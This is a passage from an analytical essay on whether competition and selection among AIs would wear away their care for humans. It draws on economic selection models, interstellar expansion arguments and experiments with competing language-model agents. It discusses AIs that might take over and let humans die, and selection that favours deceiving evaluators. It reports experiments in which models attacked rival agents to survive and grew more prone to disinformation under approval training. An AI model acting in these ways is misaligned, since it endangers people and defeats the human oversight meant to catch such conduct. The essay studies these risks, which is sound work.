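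Evolution nevertheless gave people real attachments. One likely reason is that our ancestors couldn't calculate the value of every friendship. Another is that a person who stays loyal even without benefiting from it makes a better partner, and others can partly tell who is like that. This second reason could become stronger among AIs. If auditors can inspect an AI's mind, display would be pointless, but they could also check whether the AI would betray a partner for profit, and an AI that wouldn't might get better deals.

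This is a good argument that some real commitments would last. But partners would be rewarding reliability, and a fixed rule never to break contracts might provide that just as well as affection would. Neither the rule nor the affection would protect someone who had nothing to offer.

### When one side is powerless

Another reply to Millidge was that cooperation and goodness developed among humans of similar power, and that humans' treatment of other species is not encouraging. To see why power matters so much, suppose an AI gains 1 unit this year from trading with people, and each later year's gain counts for 5% less than the one before. The trade is then worth 20 units to it in total. If seizing people's land and sunlight is worth 100 units, a threat to stop trading won't deter it. Attacking an equal would be riskier, because the AI could lose and would suffer heavy damage even if it won.

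Large differences in power don't always end badly for the weaker side. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out that people look after bees, and suggests that an AGI might keep people around because they are useful or could become useful later. Being useful now protects people only while nothing else can do the same job with fewer resources. Farmers kept far fewer horses once they had tractors. The chance that people will be useful later is a more durable reason to keep them, but an AI might need only a few people to preserve that option.

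Some people feed stray cats or give money to strangers abroad, though neither can ever help them in return. Some of this generosity may earn them a good reputation, but much of it looks like a by-product of feelings that evolved for relatives and companions. An AI's care for powerless humans might have to be a similar by-product. One reader of the talk warned that selfish, fast-copying agents could exploit people's tendency to cooperate even when they gain nothing from it. If such generosity brings the giver no benefit, competition would eventually eliminate it, although very slowly if it uses few resources.

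The writer of one reply, who appears to be Millidge himself, accepts much of this criticism. He says competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but doesn't do so systematically. He adds that cooperation among AIs might not include humans or lead to values that people would consider good. On this reading, Millidge describes one way competition could turn out well, just as Bostrom describes ways it could turn out badly.

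### What a world of locusts would contain

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the extreme case, in which selection constantly favors pure growers, or locusts. He thinks the common picture of the result, a mindless goo spreading through space, may be too bleak, because locusts would have to build spacecraft and solve new problems faster than their rivals. A simple, unintelligent grower might get ahead for a while, but intelligence would probably be an advantage against strong competitors.

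We don't know whether these intelligent locusts would be conscious. Perhaps any capable mind that can represent itself and examine its own thoughts is conscious to some degree. If so, a locust world would contain a great deal of consciousness. But if consciousness is specific to the way brains work, competition could favor designs without it, as in the outsourcing scenario. A well-supported theory of consciousness would greatly help in deciding between these possibilities.

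Carlsmith is less hopeful that pleasure would survive, though it might be connected to getting what one wants, and locusts would still want things. It is also uncertain whether beauty would survive. Many people find gazelles beautiful even though selection shaped them largely for survival, but fewer see beauty in missiles, which engineers also design for a purpose.

A locust world might at least be varied. There may be no single most competitive design, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. Constantly changing strategies could produce something more like an ecosystem than endless copies of one machine, as Millidge's plankton example suggests. Nature contains beauty and variety along with enormous suffering, and a locust world might contain a similar mixture.

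One reason to remain worried is that strong selection for one quality reliably preserves another only if the two are closely connected. Intelligence and consciousness go together in humans, and cooperation often goes with affection in mammals. But these animals all evolved from similar materials, and the connections may not hold in AI designs that evolution could never try. Carlsmith thinks a world of unrestrained competition is likely enough to be very bad that nobody should simply let it happen.

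### Value in general and care for humans

Discussions of whether good values can survive competition often combine two questions: whether anything worthwhile would be left, and whether anyone would still care about humans. The answers can differ. If every human died but the remaining AIs were conscious, curious and devoted to one another, the future would still contain a great deal of value. If agents that value only growth owned almost everything but one AI with a tiny share kept Earth habitable, billions of people might survive, though the outcome would still be a disaster by Bostrom's standard.

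The hopeful arguments mainly address whether values other than growth can survive competition, not whether AIs would spare humans. Consciousness could last because it comes with intelligence, and loyalty because it attracts partners. Caring for humans brings an AI no such benefit unless the humans have something to offer or somebody rewards the AI for it. As one reader of Millidge's talk remarked, machines could have affection and trust for one another but not for people.

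*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) makes the pessimistic case that AIs which ignore human life and property may outcompete those that protect people, and then use human settlements as raw material. It compares these AIs to "Spiegelman's monsters", the RNA strands produced in a 1960s experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. He put RNA from a virus into test tubes with an enzyme that copied it. The strands no longer needed to infect cells, and shorter ones copied faster, so after dozens of transfers to fresh tubes, most of the original sequence had disappeared.

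The comparison works if care for humans is as useless to an AI as the infection genes were to RNA in a test tube. In Lo and Zhao's model, such care can be useful because humans who can tell which AIs help them reward those AIs. To do this, humans must still have something worth giving, which is doubtful after a takeover. Other AIs might provide the reward instead, if they saw an AI's kindness to the powerless as a sign of how it would treat them if they lost power. But if they could inspect an AI's intentions toward them directly, they wouldn't need to watch how it treated humans.

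Researchers could test part of this by letting AI agents compete for computing resources over many generations, with some agents helping a party that can't return the help. If the helpers kept their share of resources even when nobody rewarded them, helping would have some other benefit that offset the resources it used, and premise 3 would fail for that kind of care. If they steadily lost ground, the speed of their decline would show how much helping disadvantaged them. Until there is such evidence, it seems safest to assume that an AI that spares humans will lose resources by doing so and get little or nothing back.

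## Whether an agent can compete first and pursue its values later

Even if sparing humans uses up resources and brings nothing back, an AI might avoid falling behind by competing first and spending those resources later. The possibility of this strategy, called deferral, is the main objection to the claim that competition removes every value except growth.

The idea appeared soon after Hanson's 1998 paper. In *Re* (Hanson 2000), an email exchange about interstellar settlers, Hal Finney doubted that any intelligent being would deliberately start a wasteful race for the stars. He thought an ordinary colonization effort might turn into one, and asked whether the founders could "lock in" certain principles in their daughter colonies to prevent this.

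### Shulman's two civilizations

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman quantified the objection. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that begin settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time, one made up of locusts and the other of eudaemonic agents, who want to fill star systems with happy and interesting lives. Shulman argued that the eudaemonic agents would be almost exactly as competitive as the locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies and only then start creating those lives.

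The eudaemonic agents' probes would differ from the locusts' only in carrying extra instructions about what to do after the race. Any probe needs star charts, a library of technology and an AI to run it, which together might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The extra instructions might add a billionth to that. Because the data would weigh little compared with the engines, shielding and machinery, Shulman guessed that the instructions might slow the probes by only a trillionth. At that rate, by the time the locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the eudaemonic agents would be 0.01 light-years behind, a distance light covers in under four days. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would matter far more. In the earlier example, a colony that spent 1% of its resources at every stop fell 1.45 million light-years behind over the same distance.

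The instructions could be even shorter if they told the probe to obey orders sent later. A civilization could then launch before it had decided what it wanted. If it took a century to decide, a radio message would catch up with a probe moving at 80% of light speed after another 400 years. But anyone able to fake the orders could take over the probes.

Even a speed handicap of one part in a trillion would be decisive in a race that never ended. Suppose the two civilizations start 10 light-years apart. The slower one would fall another 10 light-years behind only after traveling 10 trillion light-years, but with unlimited space the faster one would eventually surround it and take nearly everything beyond. In the actual universe, cosmic expansion limits probes to galaxies within some billions of light-years, so the race ends long before such a small handicap can matter.

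The instructions also have to survive repeated copying, and error correction makes this very likely. If a machine compares three copies, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given instruction, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a trillion. Error correction protects against accidental changes, but it doesn't stop probes from redesigning themselves on purpose.

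The eudaemonic agents would still have to decide how much to burn for expansion. Shulman imagined locusts behind the front dismantling whole solar systems for a one-in-10-trillion chance of getting another rocket to the frontier, or turning clusters of galaxies into telescopes to help the leaders go a trillionth faster. Eudaemonic agents would do the same wherever it gained them more than it used up. But they would gain less and less as unclaimed space ran out, and burning the last reachable stars would gain them nothing. The stars reached late are a large part of the total. If galaxies are evenly spread and the wave of expansion grows as a sphere, nearly half of them lie in the outer fifth of its radius.

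### Patience, and knowing when to stop

Hanson largely accepted this. He replied that a group controlling much of the early frontier could end up with much of what was left unburned. But it would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and wait to use each oasis until it was too far behind the front to help. He thought this required "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

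Competition would itself select for some of the patience this strategy requires, since the colonists who last at the front in Hanson's 1998 model are those willing to wait for returns on long-term investments. Foresight is harder, because an agent that stops racing too early lets its rivals pass it, and one that stops too late may use up the resources it meant to keep. Waiting too long is usually the safer mistake, provided the agent preserves its resources while it waits. A colony that sits idle for a million years beside a star like the Sun loses only about a ten-thousandth of the star's lifetime output.

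Another reader of Shulman's post suggested that nobody might bother to load probes with instructions to create happiness, since nobody gains personally from doing so. Shulman replied that sending the first probes would take a huge mobilization of resources, and that people would be unlikely to rally behind sending out "locusts" that only spread.

A more serious condition, noted by the same reader, is that the winners must be able to defend what they have won. If holding a star took everything the star produced, its owners could never safely use any of it for anything else. Deferring values therefore works only if the fighting ends as well as the expansion. Hanson thinks defenders have the advantage across interstellar distances, which would make that more likely, but this is a guess about weapons nobody has built.

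### Which investors go broke

Economists have studied a similar contest, in which investors compete for wealth while spending some of it on themselves. They asked whether people with foolish beliefs gradually lose their money in markets. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, who began working on this in 1981, also asked whether investors' preferences matter.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that under certain conditions, whether an investor survives in the long run or "vanishes", meaning their consumption shrinks toward zero, depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. They measure patience with a discount factor, which is how much an investor values consumption next year compared with the same consumption this year. Attitudes to risk, and how quickly someone tires of having more, don't affect who vanishes.

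*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley 2006) describes a simple betting economy that shows how this works. In a version with numbers added, each year is equally likely to be wet or dry. Two investors start with equal wealth, and each year both spend 5% of their wealth and invest the rest. They can buy one security that pays out only in wet years and another that pays out only in dry years. The first investor knows the correct odds and splits the money evenly between the two. The second thinks the chance of a wet year is 60%, so puts 60% of the money in the wet-year security and the rest in the other.

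A wet year multiplies the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's by 50/60, and a dry year multiplies it by 50/40, so one year of each kind raises the ratio by about 4%. After a century with 50 wet years and 50 dry ones, the first investor is 7.7 times as rich as the second, and after two such centuries about 59 times as rich. These figures are the same whether the investors spend their 5% on opera or racehorses.

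Saving can outweigh accuracy. Suppose the mistaken investor saves 98% a year instead of 95%. After 500 years, half of them wet, the mistaken investor is about 200 times as rich as the accurate one. Blume and Easley combine the two effects in a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − belief error

The belief error is the average, over what actually happens, of log(true probability / believed probability), which is zero for someone who knows the true odds. In this example, an investor's discount factor equals the share of wealth saved. The accurate investor's index is log 0.95, or −0.051. The mistaken investor's index is log 0.98 minus an error of 0.020, or −0.041. The accurate investor vanishes because the mistaken investor's index is higher.

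What the investors trade explains why their tastes don't affect who loses. Each sells claims on outcomes that seem unlikely or too far off to care about, and buys claims on the rest. The less patient or less accurate investor eventually has almost no claim on what actually happens. Attitudes to risk change how fast this happens but not who loses, provided total consumption has an upper limit.

This result gives only limited support to deferral. Patience is itself a value, and the market selects for it, so someone who cares more about the next ten years than the next ten billion loses ground because of what they value. Both investors also keep spending forever, while a locust saves everything. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) describes their 1992 work on investors who follow fixed rules, in which the winner saves at the highest rate and bets according to the true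 odds. An investor who spends even a little every year therefore keeps losing ground to a locust. To keep up, an agent has to spend nothing until the race ends, so it can pursue its values later only if the race does end.

### Where tastes matter again

In a growing economy, investors' tastes can determine which of them survive. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) shows that the survival index then includes an extra term, which depends on the economy's growth rate and on how quickly each investor's satisfaction levels off as consumption rises.

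Suppose two investors are equally patient and have the same beliefs. The first's satisfaction rises with the square root of consumption, and the second's with its logarithm, which flattens faster. They begin with equal consumption, and the total available doubles every ten years. After a century, the second investor gets about 2% of the total. The second investor gains less from being rich later and so chooses to consume more while everyone is still poor, despite being just as patient.

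The difference could matter among AIs, because they would probably compete during a period of very fast growth. An AI that wants as many paperclips or happy lives as possible values the millionth star about as much as the first, so it is willing to wait in order to have more. An AI with a modest goal, such as keeping eight billion people alive, has less reason to wait, because a million extra stars add little once those people are safe.

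The theorem also requires complete markets, meaning that investors can bet on every possible outcome. Without them, overconfident investors can end up with most of the wealth. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an investor correctly expects an asset to double in value each period, while a rival expects it to triple and therefore saves more. The accurate investor's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to under 2% in ten periods, because nobody can bet against the optimist. Nobody sells bets on who will settle a given galaxy either, so settlers who overestimate their chances might invest more in the race and get ahead of more accurate rivals.

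All of these models also assume that investors can't rob one another. If they can, an AI that saved for a century could lose everything to one that spent the century building weapons.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Strategy-stealing is named after a mathematical argument about some two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win these games, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that, roughly, whatever a misaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources and AIs of their own could do too. On this view, someone who starts with 1% of the resources should end up with about 1% of the influence, whatever they want it for.

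In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith argued that the assumption that an agent can compete first and pursue its values later may well fail in important ways. His main example is locusts, agents that value only expansion. A paperclip maximizer and someone who wants to create happy lives can behave identically until it is time to build something. Neither wants to burn a galaxy just to reach the next one 1% sooner, so they might agree not to. A locust has no other use for the galaxy, so it has no reason to agree.

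An agent can still copy a locust, but it may have to destroy most of what it wanted. Suppose a eudaemonic agent and a locust are equally strong, and keeping pace requires burning 90% of every galaxy. If the eudaemonic agent burns as much as the locust, it ends up with half the galaxies and a tenth of their resources, or 5% of the total. If it refuses, and the locust takes 99% of the galaxies, it gets 1%. Copying is the better choice, and the agent's values survive. But if its rival had been a paperclip maximizer that agreed to expand slowly, the agent could have kept 50%.

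The real figure depends on how much burning resources helps an agent win the race. Sandberg's calculations suggest that expanding quickly would by itself use up only a small share of the available resources. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that whoever reaches resources first can defend them with little effort, and so guessed that unrestrained locusts would destroy about 20% of the future's value on average. The reader also admitted that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they can't dodge. If so, defenders might have to give up much of that efficiency.

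Locusts also have to exist before anyone needs to match them. Carlsmith acknowledges that he can choose the rival, and that it would be surprising if no imaginable values had an advantage over good ones. Blume and Easley quote the economist Armen Alchian's remark that the fastest runner wins a race even when everyone is loafing. If every competitor eventually wants to use its resources for something, they might all hold back a little without losing ground to each other, though a single locust with enough resources would end that.

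### Values that apply during the race

Carlsmith's other examples involve rivals less strange than a locust. An agent may have moral constraints that its rivals lack. If it won't lie, steal or break promises, it can't copy a competitor that does. It also can't put these constraints off until it has won, because by then it would already have violated them.

The winning strategy may also be harmful in itself. If the fastest way to grow involves tyranny or a great deal of suffering, an agent that objects to these has to cause them or fall behind. One reader of Shulman's post worried that the probes might have experiences, and that one running out of energy between the stars might feel something like starvation. Shulman thought later happy lives would easily outweigh this, since probes are mostly fuel and machinery, with little room for minds. That answer is reasonable for someone who adds up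 happiness across the universe, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks it is wrong to make the probes suffer at all.

An agent may also be responsible for someone fragile, such as biological humans in Carlsmith's example. It then has to defend a place it would otherwise abandon, and its enemies can threaten those it protects. A rival with nobody to protect can move its machines wherever they grow fastest.

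Values differ greatly in how much they lose by waiting.

| What the agent wants | If it waits until the race is over |
|---|---|
| As many happy lives as possible | It loses very little, and may gain by having more resources |
| Music, science or beautiful cities | It can start again, if it has kept the records it needs |
| Never to deceive anyone | It has already deceived people if the race required it |
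| The survival of the human species | It can raise new humans, if it has kept the means to do so |
| The survival of the people now alive | It can do nothing for anyone who has died |

### What it takes to keep the same values

Deferral also works only if the agent, or whatever has replaced it, still wants the same things at the end. Some people give to charity while they are young because they fear losing the wish to do so. Checking that successors keep the agent's values takes effort, which a rival can save if it wants its successors to be powerful whatever they value. Such a rival can adopt each new design at once and spread copies of itself freely. Countries have founded colonies that later broke away, and some of those colonies became far more powerful than a cautious country would have allowed.

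Suppose that two AIs start with equal resources and double them with every new design. The careful AI takes 10% longer per doubling because it checks each design for changed values, and the careless AI skips this check. When the careless AI has doubled its resources 10 times, the careful one has 53% as much. When the careless AI has doubled them 50 times, the careful one has 4% as much.

People disagree about whether checking would be such a burden. An advanced AI has a strong reason to check, since a successor with different aims might turn on it. Even a paperclip maximizer would avoid building a successor that didn't care about paperclips. An AI might also need only a few redesigns, and once it had worked out how to pass on its aims, later checks would take much less effort. But each successor would be more capable than the last and might be harder to check. An AI built from a neural network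 might not know which parts of the network make it want paperclips, and then it couldn't simply copy those parts into a new design.

If technology eventually stops improving, as Hanson assumes for his frontier, agents can stop redesigning themselves and go back to making exact copies. Most of the burden would then come early, while AIs were improving fastest. Shulman's probes would largely avoid this burden, but AIs competing on Earth would not.

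Competing might also change what an agent wants. People who spend decades making money so they can do something else sometimes end up wanting only the money. An agent that spends millions of years treating growth as a means might come to value it for its own sake, especially if doing so gives it a slight competitive advantage.

The experiment suggested earlier, in which AI agents compete over many generations, could also test deferral. Some agents would start with an aim that doesn't help them compete, and all of them would be able to redesign themselves. Researchers would then end the competition and check whether the agents that started with that aim had kept up with the others and now pursued it.

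### Why people cannot wait

An AI could defer its values without losing them and still be too late to spare humans. Suppose an AI that cares slightly about humans competes with its rivals for ten years, intending to look after people once it has won. In the third year, its factories make Earth unlivable. By the tenth year, it has a large share of the solar system and its values are unchanged, but no humans are left.

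An agent that competes first could still do a great deal of good by its own standards later. If it cares about human happiness in general, it could create far more people than have ever lived. Shulman's argument is about how much of the universe could end up as worthwhile lives, and the eight billion people alive at the start would be a tiny share of that total.

Selection for patience could even make things worse for people alive during the competition. An impatient AI that wanted people to be safe now might give up some of its position to protect them. The AIs that do best in a long competition are those most willing to postpone their other goals, and some may let people die while sincerely planning a wonderful future for humanity.

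Humans might not need protection for very long, because the main danger to Earth comes before the competition moves on to other stars. If that early period lasts five years, an AI that wants to spare humans has to protect them for that long, and can then give them whatever it likes.

An AI might also be able to borrow. In Blume and Easley's complete markets, someone can consume more now by agreeing to consume less later. An AI could offer its rivals some of the stars it expects to own if they give it energy now or leave Earth alone. It would then end up with slightly less instead of losing the competition. But its rivals would need to believe that it would survive long enough to deliver, and that it would keep its word after it no longer needed them.

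### Shelters and stored brains

An AI that can neither borrow nor wait might protect people in some reduced form and restore the rest of their lives later. For example, it could keep them alive in shelters underground or in space while industry used the planet's surface. They would survive in the ordinary sense, though life there might be cramped and unpleasant for years. The AI could postpone most of what they need for a good life, including forests, cities and freedom.

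The outcome depends heavily on how many people the shelter holds. A shelter for 10,000 people might prevent human extinction, but it would save only one in every 800,000 people now alive, which is almost the worst possible outcome in terms of deaths. An AI with only a slight interest in humans might be content with such a small shelter, particularly if it values the existence of humans and not the wishes of particular ones. Frozen embryos would take up even less room, but would save nobody now alive.

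Scanning comes closer to true deferral, because an AI could store the scans, use the planet without keeping it habitable, and run the minds when the race was over. Whether the people would have survived depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. On one view, a mind with all your memories, attachments and habits of thought is you, so you would survive the interruption. On another, you are a particular living body, which died, and the software is someone else who remembers your life.

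More evidence about brains won't settle that disagreement. It could show whether a scan captures everything that shapes how a person thinks and feels, but someone who accepted that the copy was perfect could still deny that it was them. This supports Redwood Research's rule that scanning counts as death unless the person would accept it on reflection. Under that rule, the same scanning program might count as saving some people and killing others. An AI that respected people's wishes would therefore have to ask them, or predict their answers very well, and would still need a shelter for everyone who refused.

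Even people who would accept scanning have reason to worry about what happens afterwards. The stored minds can't object if the AI keeps postponing their return, and they can't find another protector if it loses. The AI wouldn't have to win the race to bring them back, since a small share of one star's energy would be plenty. But it would have to survive with the records intact and still want to run them. If these two conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of being met, a person who agrees to be scanned has a 64% chance of waking up.

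## Whether AI systems vary and inherit values as selection requires

Shulman's probes carry exact copies of their builders' instructions, and Blume and Easley's investors never change their preferences. The values of real AIs may be less stable. A developer can copy a finished model exactly, retrain it or replace it with a new design, and an AI that builds its own successors could do the same. Long-run selection can remove care for humans only if AIs differ in how much they care, their successors resemble them in this, and those that care less spread faster.

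In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) made the first full case that AIs will meet these conditions. He imagines companies giving AIs similar jobs under different rules. Some AIs must never break the law, while others need only avoid getting caught. An AI with the looser rule has every option a stricter one has, plus some profitable illegal ones, so it tends to earn more and other companies adopt it. As AIs take over more decisions, including the design of later AIs, human intentions have less influence on which AIs spread. Hendrycks calls the winners selfish, meaning that their behavior helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it.

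### How much AIs differ

Hendrycks expects many kinds of AI because armies, companies and individuals want different things, and because a group of specialists usually does better than a group of identical generalists. These are good reasons to expect AIs to differ in skills but weaker reasons to expect them to differ in values, since an accounting AI and a missile-guidance AI could care about humans equally.

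A million exact copies of one model add no variety, because they are all the same type. Lo and Zhao point out that such copies share the same weights (the numbers set by training) and often the same infrastructure, so one fault can affect them all at once. A race among five companies' AIs might therefore involve only five sets of values, or fewer if the companies train on similar text by similar methods. If all five AIs gave up the same share of their resources to keep people alive, their relative positions would not change.

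Retraining and redesign create differences among AI systems, some of them accidental. A single serious competitor willing to let people die may be enough to put pressure on the rest.

### Whether successors inherit values

An exact copy of a model has all its values, and error correction can keep accidental changes negligible. Hendrycks thinks AIs would also inherit a good deal without exact copying. A company that trains a new model from scratch usually reuses architectures, data and training environments that worked before, and AIs can imitate earlier AIs. He argues that even very fast change doesn't break inheritance, as long as each generation resembles the one before it.

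But a new model can resemble its predecessor in ability and still have different values. A company could reuse an architecture and nearly all the training text, then give the new model different aims by changing only the last stage of training. An AI designing its successor could make the same change, by choice or by mistake.

The Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, shows why this matters:

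change in average = effect of selection + effect of changes between parents and successors

Suppose half of all AIs spend 2% of their resources on humans and the rest spend nothing, so the average is 1%. In one generation the spenders multiply their numbers by 1.08 and the others by 1.10. Selection then lowers the average by about 0.009 percentage points. If one in twenty of the spenders' successors also stops spending on humans because of redesign, the average falls by a further 0.05 points, more than five times the drop from selection. Redesign could therefore eliminate care for humans without any competition. If each redesign has a 95% chance of preserving that care, a lineage has a 36% chance of still caring after 20 redesigns and a 0.6% chance after 100, assuming that lost care never returns.

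AIs can also pass on what they learn during their working lives, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes, and they can borrow from rivals. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue that so much borrowing would weaken natural selection because it mixes lines of descent. An AI could use strategy-stealing to adopt a rival's better factory design without adopting the rival's indifference to humans.

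| How the next AI comes about | New differences in values | Whether it inherits the old values |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | Almost none | Yes |
| Retraining a copy | Some, intended or accidental | Partly, and developers may find it hard to check |
| A new design | Possibly very large | Only if the designer wants this and knows how to do it |
| Borrowing a rival's methods | Few, if the borrower takes only the methods | It keeps the borrower's values, not the rival's |

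### When redesign still leads to the fastest growers

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models a population in which every AI designs its own descendants. Biological mutations are mostly small and random, but an AI in his model may design something quite unlike itself, and no lineage returns to an earlier design. An AI's fitness is the amount of computing resources that humans give to its descendants.

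Average fitness need not rise in this model. A line of AIs could keep designing less successful successors until it died out. Long-run success depends on how well an AI's whole line of descendants does, which can differ greatly from how well the AI itself does. Suppose one design triples its numbers each generation, but only half of its successors work. Another doubles its numbers, but 90% of its successors work. The first design multiplies by 1.5 per generation and the second by 1.8, so if both start with equal numbers, the second will be about six times as numerous after ten generations.

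Selection therefore favors AIs that check whether their successors can grow, but it favors checking whether those successors still care about humans only if caring helps them grow.

Harris proves a much stronger result for the case where fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance, however small, of producing a "locked" copy that only ever makes exact copies of itself. Nearly the whole population then eventually comes close to the highest fitness that any lineage can reach, because locked copies preserve the best types found so far while redesign produces new ones. The copying condition seems easy for software to meet, since saving the current version of a program is trivial.

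The theorem supports the long-run argument well. If sparing humans lowered the highest fitness an AI could reach, the AIs that spared them would end up with a negligible share. But the theorem gives no date by which this happens, and it requires an upper limit on fitness. Without one, a new design can keep overtaking all the locked copies, and many of its own successors may be failures. The model also assumes that AIs don't communicate or adjust their designs to what others do, though capable rivals surely would do both.

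### Whether the AIs that care less spread faster

Hendrycks expects AIs to spread if they are useful, merely seem useful, are hard for people to switch off, or are good at gaining power. He also stresses that several generations of AIs could pass in minutes. Suppose a type that cares about humans does 1% worse per generation than one that doesn't. If it starts as half the population, it falls to 1% after about 457 generations, which would take 38 years at one generation a month or 19 days at one an hour.

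An AI that rewrites itself every hour on the same computers goes through many generations without gaining any resources, so its short generation time is a misleading measure of how fast it could displace its rivals. To displace them, it must turn each improvement into more chips, energy or factories, and building these takes longer than editing software.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for selection, but deny that this makes selfish AIs likely. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Breeders choose which traits spread, and so far humans have likewise chosen which AIs to develop, release and discard. The result may still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AIs.

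Market competition doesn't necessarily take control away from the breeder either. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators set standards. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and even its makers don't understand how it works inside, but they note that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA.

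Unlike a crop, an AI may be able to work out what the people selecting it are looking for. If evaluators mistake a deceptive AI for a useful one, Harris shows that selection favors deception along with real usefulness, and he suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model in use gains nothing from deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This argument holds if developers ignore how the model performs in use, but it is less convincing if customers keep the versions that seem to do well and drop the others.

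The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* summarizes a 2026 paper that separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Both the paper and Boudry warn that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but they differ on how close it is (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry 2026, *Reply to Boudry*). Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves.

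The question of sparing humans assumes that AIs already have the power to let people die, so humans would no longer be selecting AIs as breeders select animals. Boudry and Friederich argue that selection might still not be blind, because advanced AIs would plan their own development and have no reason to submit to a "bumbling process" of evolution.

This works well for a single AI in charge of everything, which could settle what its successors value. It works much less well for several rivals, because each could plan its successors carefully but none would choose which lineage wins. Similarly, companies that plan their products carefully can still go bankrupt. Once AIs choose their own successors, the domestication reply therefore holds only if one AI controls the others or they agree on limits, and in either case premise 4 fails.

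### Experiments with competing agents

Researchers have begun to test small parts of this with language models. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) gives the clearest example of selection. In it, 20 agents did difficult arithmetic for 25 rounds. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. When one went bankrupt, the model created a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

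In one market, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced and nothing for wrong answers. An agent using the initial average of 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. By the end, average use had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy to 10%. Surviving prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs of this market, all surviving agents descended from a single founder.

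The agents never learned the rules or saw their results, so they couldn't have planned this. Nobody selected for wrong answers either. Accuracy collapsed because the model needs to write out its working to get the sums right, and the market penalized writing. Care for humans could disappear in the same way if it depended on a habit that slowed an AI down, or it could survive if it came with a habit that helped.

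Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change varied too much across the ten runs to rule out chance. If the rise was real, rewriting prompts improves accuracy even without selection, an effect that the second term of the Price equation allows for. An earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), which Pilgrim and colleagues describe, had no such control. Its agents played a game about giving for ten generations, and the better-scoring half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o.

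*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested selection for audience approval. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and El and Zou retrained each model on the winning messages. Harmful content became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons with the untrained models, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In the most extreme case, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

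But Llama's share on the same task fell from 7.8% to 5.5% while its posts also became more popular. And after one kind of training, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, although its win rate improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Lying doesn't seem to explain the gains in either case. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can damage honesty as a side effect, but weaker evidence that competition rewards dishonesty.

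Scarcity has mixed effects. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents do jobs to earn the energy that keeps them active. When the experimenters halved the number of jobs, larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, while three small models lasted to the end. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes 20 simulations of a hunter-gatherer society whose members had different moral outlooks. Selfish agents did badly, while those who helped everyone or only those who helped them survived most reliably. Because the agents needed one another to survive, the results support Millidge's argument about cooperation among rough equals more than they support any hope for the powerless.

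In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. An agent could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the two Gemini 2.5 models in half of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and shared in 83%. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate dropped to 17%. All the rates are multiples of a sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model, so the percentages are only rough estimates.

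This last experiment involved no selection over generations. Reproducing would have taken 150 units, far more than either agent had, and the models never changed but only reacted to immediate danger. None of these experiments gave AIs power over whether any human survived, or let them compete for the factories and energy that such power would require.

### Selection and anticipation

An AI that foresees being outcompeted can change its conduct at once, as Bostrom expected of powers that see themselves losing. Its values can stay the same. Unlike selection, which works even if nobody understands what is happening, this kind of change requires the AI to understand its position.

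The difference matters a lot in a short race. Suppose the race lasts five years and every AI builds a successor once a month. A type that does 1% worse per generation would fall from 50% of the total to only about 35%, so selection would barely have started. But if an AI calculated in the first week that protecting people would cause it to lose, it could abandon them that day. With only three or four competitors, each running copies of a single model, there might be no evolution at all, and one might win because it started with more computers.

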